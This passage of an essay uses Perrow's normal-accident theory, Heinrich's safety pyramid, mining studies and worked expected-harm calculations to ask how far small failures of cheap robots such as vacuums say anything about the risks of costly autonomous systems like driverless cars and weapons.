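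A vacuum that runs while its owner sleeps is fully autonomous by Scharre's definition, because nobody can intervene until morning. His own household example is a thermostat in an empty house. The vacuum does little damage mainly because it is slow and light. A 4 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m per second has 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 39 mph, the speed at which Uber's car hit the woman in Tempe, has about 300,000 joules.

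### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that serious accidents may be rare but are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways nobody planned. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next before anyone has time to respond.

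In Scharre's retelling, the accident began when a seal leaked and moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their water line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down but stayed hot, so the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed, then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All these faults were in place within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

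In Perrow's theory, small failures can contribute to large ones. The leaky seal was a minor fault, but it mattered because of what it could affect. A robot vacuum may be complicated inside, but few other systems depend on it. When it jams on a sock, nothing else in the house stops working, so its failures are poor evidence about the chains of events that worried Perrow. The textbook prices are a better small-scale example, because each program followed its own rule correctly and the problem came from the connection between them.

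"Inevitable" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. If an accident has probability p each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. That chance reaches 63% after a century if p is one in 100, and after a million years if p is one in a million. Both accidents are inevitable in Perrow's sense, but a government would treat them very differently.

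Moura, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from accidents*, note that Perrow suggested discontinuing technologies such as nuclear plants and nuclear weapons. The US Navy's experience with submarines suggests that less drastic measures can work. Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. In the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which SUBSAFE hadn't certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Submarines changed in other ways over those decades, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such standards to every autonomous weapon.

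### The failures a maker decides to accept

The main argument against learning from cheap robots is that their makers accept many failures on purpose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of owners would have a $200 mess that a $20 sensor could prevent. The sensor would save an average of $4 per robot, so a maker who looks only at these costs will leave it out. If a $20 sensor prevents a $10 million accident in one machine out of 100,000, it saves an average of $100 per machine, so it is well worth fitting. A vacuum's failure may therefore show only that preventing it would have cost more than it saved. The first Roomba, for example, had no map because of cost.

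How much a failure should change your mind depends on how hard the maker tried to prevent it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some hazard is too difficult for even a well-funded team to recognise. A cheap robot without the necessary sensor would miss the hazard 90% of the time if it is that difficult, and perhaps 80% of the time if it isn't, so its failure raises your estimate only to 11%. A team that had spent years and a great deal of money on the problem might fail 90% of the time in the difficult case but only 15% in the easier one, so its failure would raise your estimate to 40%. Similarly, a recent vacuum that still hits waste despite having a camera and a trained model is stronger evidence of difficulty than Newton's older Roomba.

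The argument from cost depends on the maker knowing about the failure and paying for it. Pedestrians suffer much of the harm when a driverless car fails, and Uber cut its test crews from two people to one before the crash in Tempe.

Costly systems also have more software that can contain errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors, though most would presumably be trivial. According to Scharre, NASA's engineers removed every error from the space shuttle's software, but it had only about 500,000 lines, and he considers their labour-intensive process unworkable for much larger programs.

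### Heinrich's pyramid

Safety researchers have argued over a similar inference for nearly a century, and have data on it. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich published a study of workplace accidents that led to a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. People usually draw this as a triangle or pyramid. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, explain that he analysed about 50,000 incidents, but that nobody can check the ratio because his original data are unavailable. Many safety programmes assume that reducing the small accidents at the bottom will also reduce the deaths at the top. That assumption holds only if the ratio stays fixed or if small and large accidents have the same causes.

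The evidence does not support the fixed ratio. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a study of seven multinational companies, found that the ratio differed among them. It also cites US figures in which the rate of nonfatal recordable injuries fell by 51% in 15 years while the rate of deaths fell by 25.5%. If the ratio were fixed, both rates would have fallen by the same percentage.

Singer, Marshall and Hirmas (2018) also rejected fixed proportions, using data from more than 50,000 Chilean companies, but found the discrepancy too small to matter in practice. They still recommend using minor accidents to gauge a firm's overall safety. The two findings are compatible because the Chilean data cover only 28 months, and a ratio can change much more over 15 years.

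A more modest claim is that small accidents at a workplace make a later death there more likely. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Heinrich Revisited*, using data on 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Each additional near miss in one year was associated with an 8% higher chance of a fatal accident the next year. But large mines have more accidents of every kind, and when the researchers adjusted for hours worked, the increase fell to 2%. For each permanently disabling injury, the chance of a later death was more than six times as high before this adjustment and 37% higher after it.

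In *Lagging or leading?* (2020), Yorio, Haas and colleagues studied 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 and found a 3% increase per near miss, but no significant effect of disabling injuries. The near-miss result has therefore been more consistent than the pyramid's pattern of worse injuries being stronger warnings. They also found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal accident. Some of these mines may have become more dangerous, but people probably also report more after a colleague has died, so a count of small failures depends partly on how closely people are looking.

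Near misses and deaths in the mines often had different causes. In the data that Moore and colleagues used, vehicles and other powered haulage equipment accounted for 29% of deaths but only 0.4% of near misses. Roof falls accounted for 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths. The reporting rules explain some of the difference. Mines must report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but the list of reportable events doesn't include a truck narrowly missing a miner.

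Researchers now try to distinguish small accidents that might easily have been fatal, such as a fall from a height, from those unlikely to have been, such as a back strain from lifting a box. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* classified 21% of reported cases as having the potential for serious injury or death. In *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People*, experts assessed construction accidents without knowing how badly anyone was hurt. They found no differences in cause between serious accidents and near misses that could have been serious. Compared with accidents that caused minor injuries, both more often lacked a proper safeguard or a work plan that people followed.

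That last result follows partly from the study's definitions. A potentially serious near miss had to involve more than 1,500 joules of energy and no direct safeguard, while a minor injury had to involve less than 500 joules. But the same paper describes Dutch research by Bellamy, who found that fatal and nonfatal accidents involving the same type of hazard shared the same causes, in different proportions. NQA's *Death of the Safety Triangle* (2015) describes a case where the hazards differed. It reports that the inquiry into the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery found little relationship between everyday near misses and the circumstances that lead to a major process disaster.

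Small accidents can also be a sign of how well an organisation is run. In *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) studied 31 utility and construction organisations. Those with lower injury rates went on to have better safety briefings and better control of high-energy hazards. However, the researchers reject the idea that preventing minor injuries is enough to prevent deaths.

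The evidence for the pyramid comes from within a single mine, company or type of hazard. A vacuum maker and an air-defence unit have different managers, equipment and hazards, so there is no comparable reason to expect one's failures to predict the other's. A driverless taxi entering an empty closed lane is much closer to the near misses that safety researchers find useful, because the same company, software and two-tonne car will be involved next time.

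### Calculating expected harm

The long-run average harm from a machine depends on three quantities:

expected harm = uses × failures per use × harm per failure

The invented numbers below compare a robot vacuum with a larger autonomous system that fails a thousandth as often but does a million times as much harm per failure. One unit of harm is one ruined rug.

| | Vacuum | Costly system |
|---|---|---|
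| Failures per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm per use | 0.001 | 1 |
| Uses per day, all machines | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm per day | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Each use of the higher-stakes system does a thousand times more expected harm than a use of the vacuum, even though the system fails less often. To match the vacuum's expected harm per use, its makers would have to reduce failures to one in a billion uses. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure.

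The vacuums still do ten times as much total harm per day, because people use them 10,000 times as often, but that harm is spread across about 10,000 ruined rugs. The high-stakes system fails about once in 1,000 days and does a million units of harm each time. It has a 48% chance of getting through its first two years without a failure, so a clean early record would be weak evidence that it is safe.

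Small changes to the invented numbers don't affect this comparison much, but real estimates can be wrong by far more. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. As Scharre points out, NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, so the engineers were probably closer. The estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, which is enough to cancel out the whole difference in expected harm per use between the two machines in the table.

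A low failure rate can also sound safer than it is. Scharre imagines a weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of firing on friendly forces each time it encounters them. In a campaign with millions of such encounters, as in Iraq in 2003, it could fire on them hundreds of times.

### One flaw in 7,000 homes

The formula gives the average harm, but not whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that when Sammy Azdoufal tried an app he had made to control his own DJI Romo vacuum in early 2026, about 7,000 Romos in at least 24 countries responded. The flaw gave access to live video, microphone audio, floor maps and cleaning routes. BGR places it in the manufacturer's central systems, so a household could be exposed even if it maintained its own vacuum perfectly. DJI fixed the problem with automatic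 patches.

This was a security flaw rather than a misperception, but it clearly illustrates a shared failure, in which one fault affects every machine running the same software. Suppose each of 7,000 robots has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, about seven will fail each day, and a day with 30 failures will almost never happen. If they all share one flaw with the same daily chance of appearing, the average is still seven failures a day, but none will fail on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 7,000 will fail on the remaining day.

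Machines with the same software fail at the same time only if something triggers the flaw in all of them. The Roombas of 2016 may all have been unable to detect dog waste, but they didn't all ruin a rug on the night Newton's did, because most floors had no dog waste on them. In Scharre's account of an F-22 deployment to the Pacific, eight fighters with the same software crossed the international date line together, which triggered a flaw that shut down all their onboard computers. His source is a retired general's remark on television, so the details are uncertain.

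A shared trigger can also disable backup equipment. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators when an earthquake cut its power in 2011. The resulting tsunami came over the flood wall and disabled 12 of them. If each generator had an independent one in ten chance of failing, the chance of any particular 12 all failing would be about one in a trillion.

Thousands of human operators are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, and Scharre considers this variety a protection that identical weapons would lack. For vacuums, it hardly matters whether 7,000 messes happen on one night or over several years. But an army that fired on its own forces everywhere at once could lose a battle or widen a war. Because simultaneous failures could do much more harm than the same failures would separately, a fixed figure for harm per failure is too low for such a system.

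Sharing also affects how to count the evidence. The 7,000 exposed Romos amount to one finding about DJI's security, not 7,000 independent ones.

### Existence, frequency and severity

A small failure is good evidence that a kind of failure exists, such as a robot doing damage it can't sense, and a reason to test other machines for it. For example, an engineer can run a driverless car's software through a simulated collision in which the sensors stop detecting the person, and check whether the car stays where it is. The evidence about the car would come from that test rather than from what happened to Newton's rug.

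Small failures in one kind of machine are almost no help in estimating how often another kind fails. Even within one industry, rates are hard to compare. Companies count injuries by a standard definition and divide by hours worked, but the Construction Safety Research Alliance found that using these rates to compare companies is statistically invalid in nearly every practical circumstance. Waymo's fleet record is a far better guide to how often driverless cars fail than any collection of anecdotes about robot vacuums.

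How bad a failure will be depends on the machine's energy, how long it can run before someone intervenes, how many machines share the flaw, and who is nearby. Engineers can work out much of this from the design before anything goes wrong. For example, they know a two-tonne car can kill someone at 39 mph, even if it has never hit anything.
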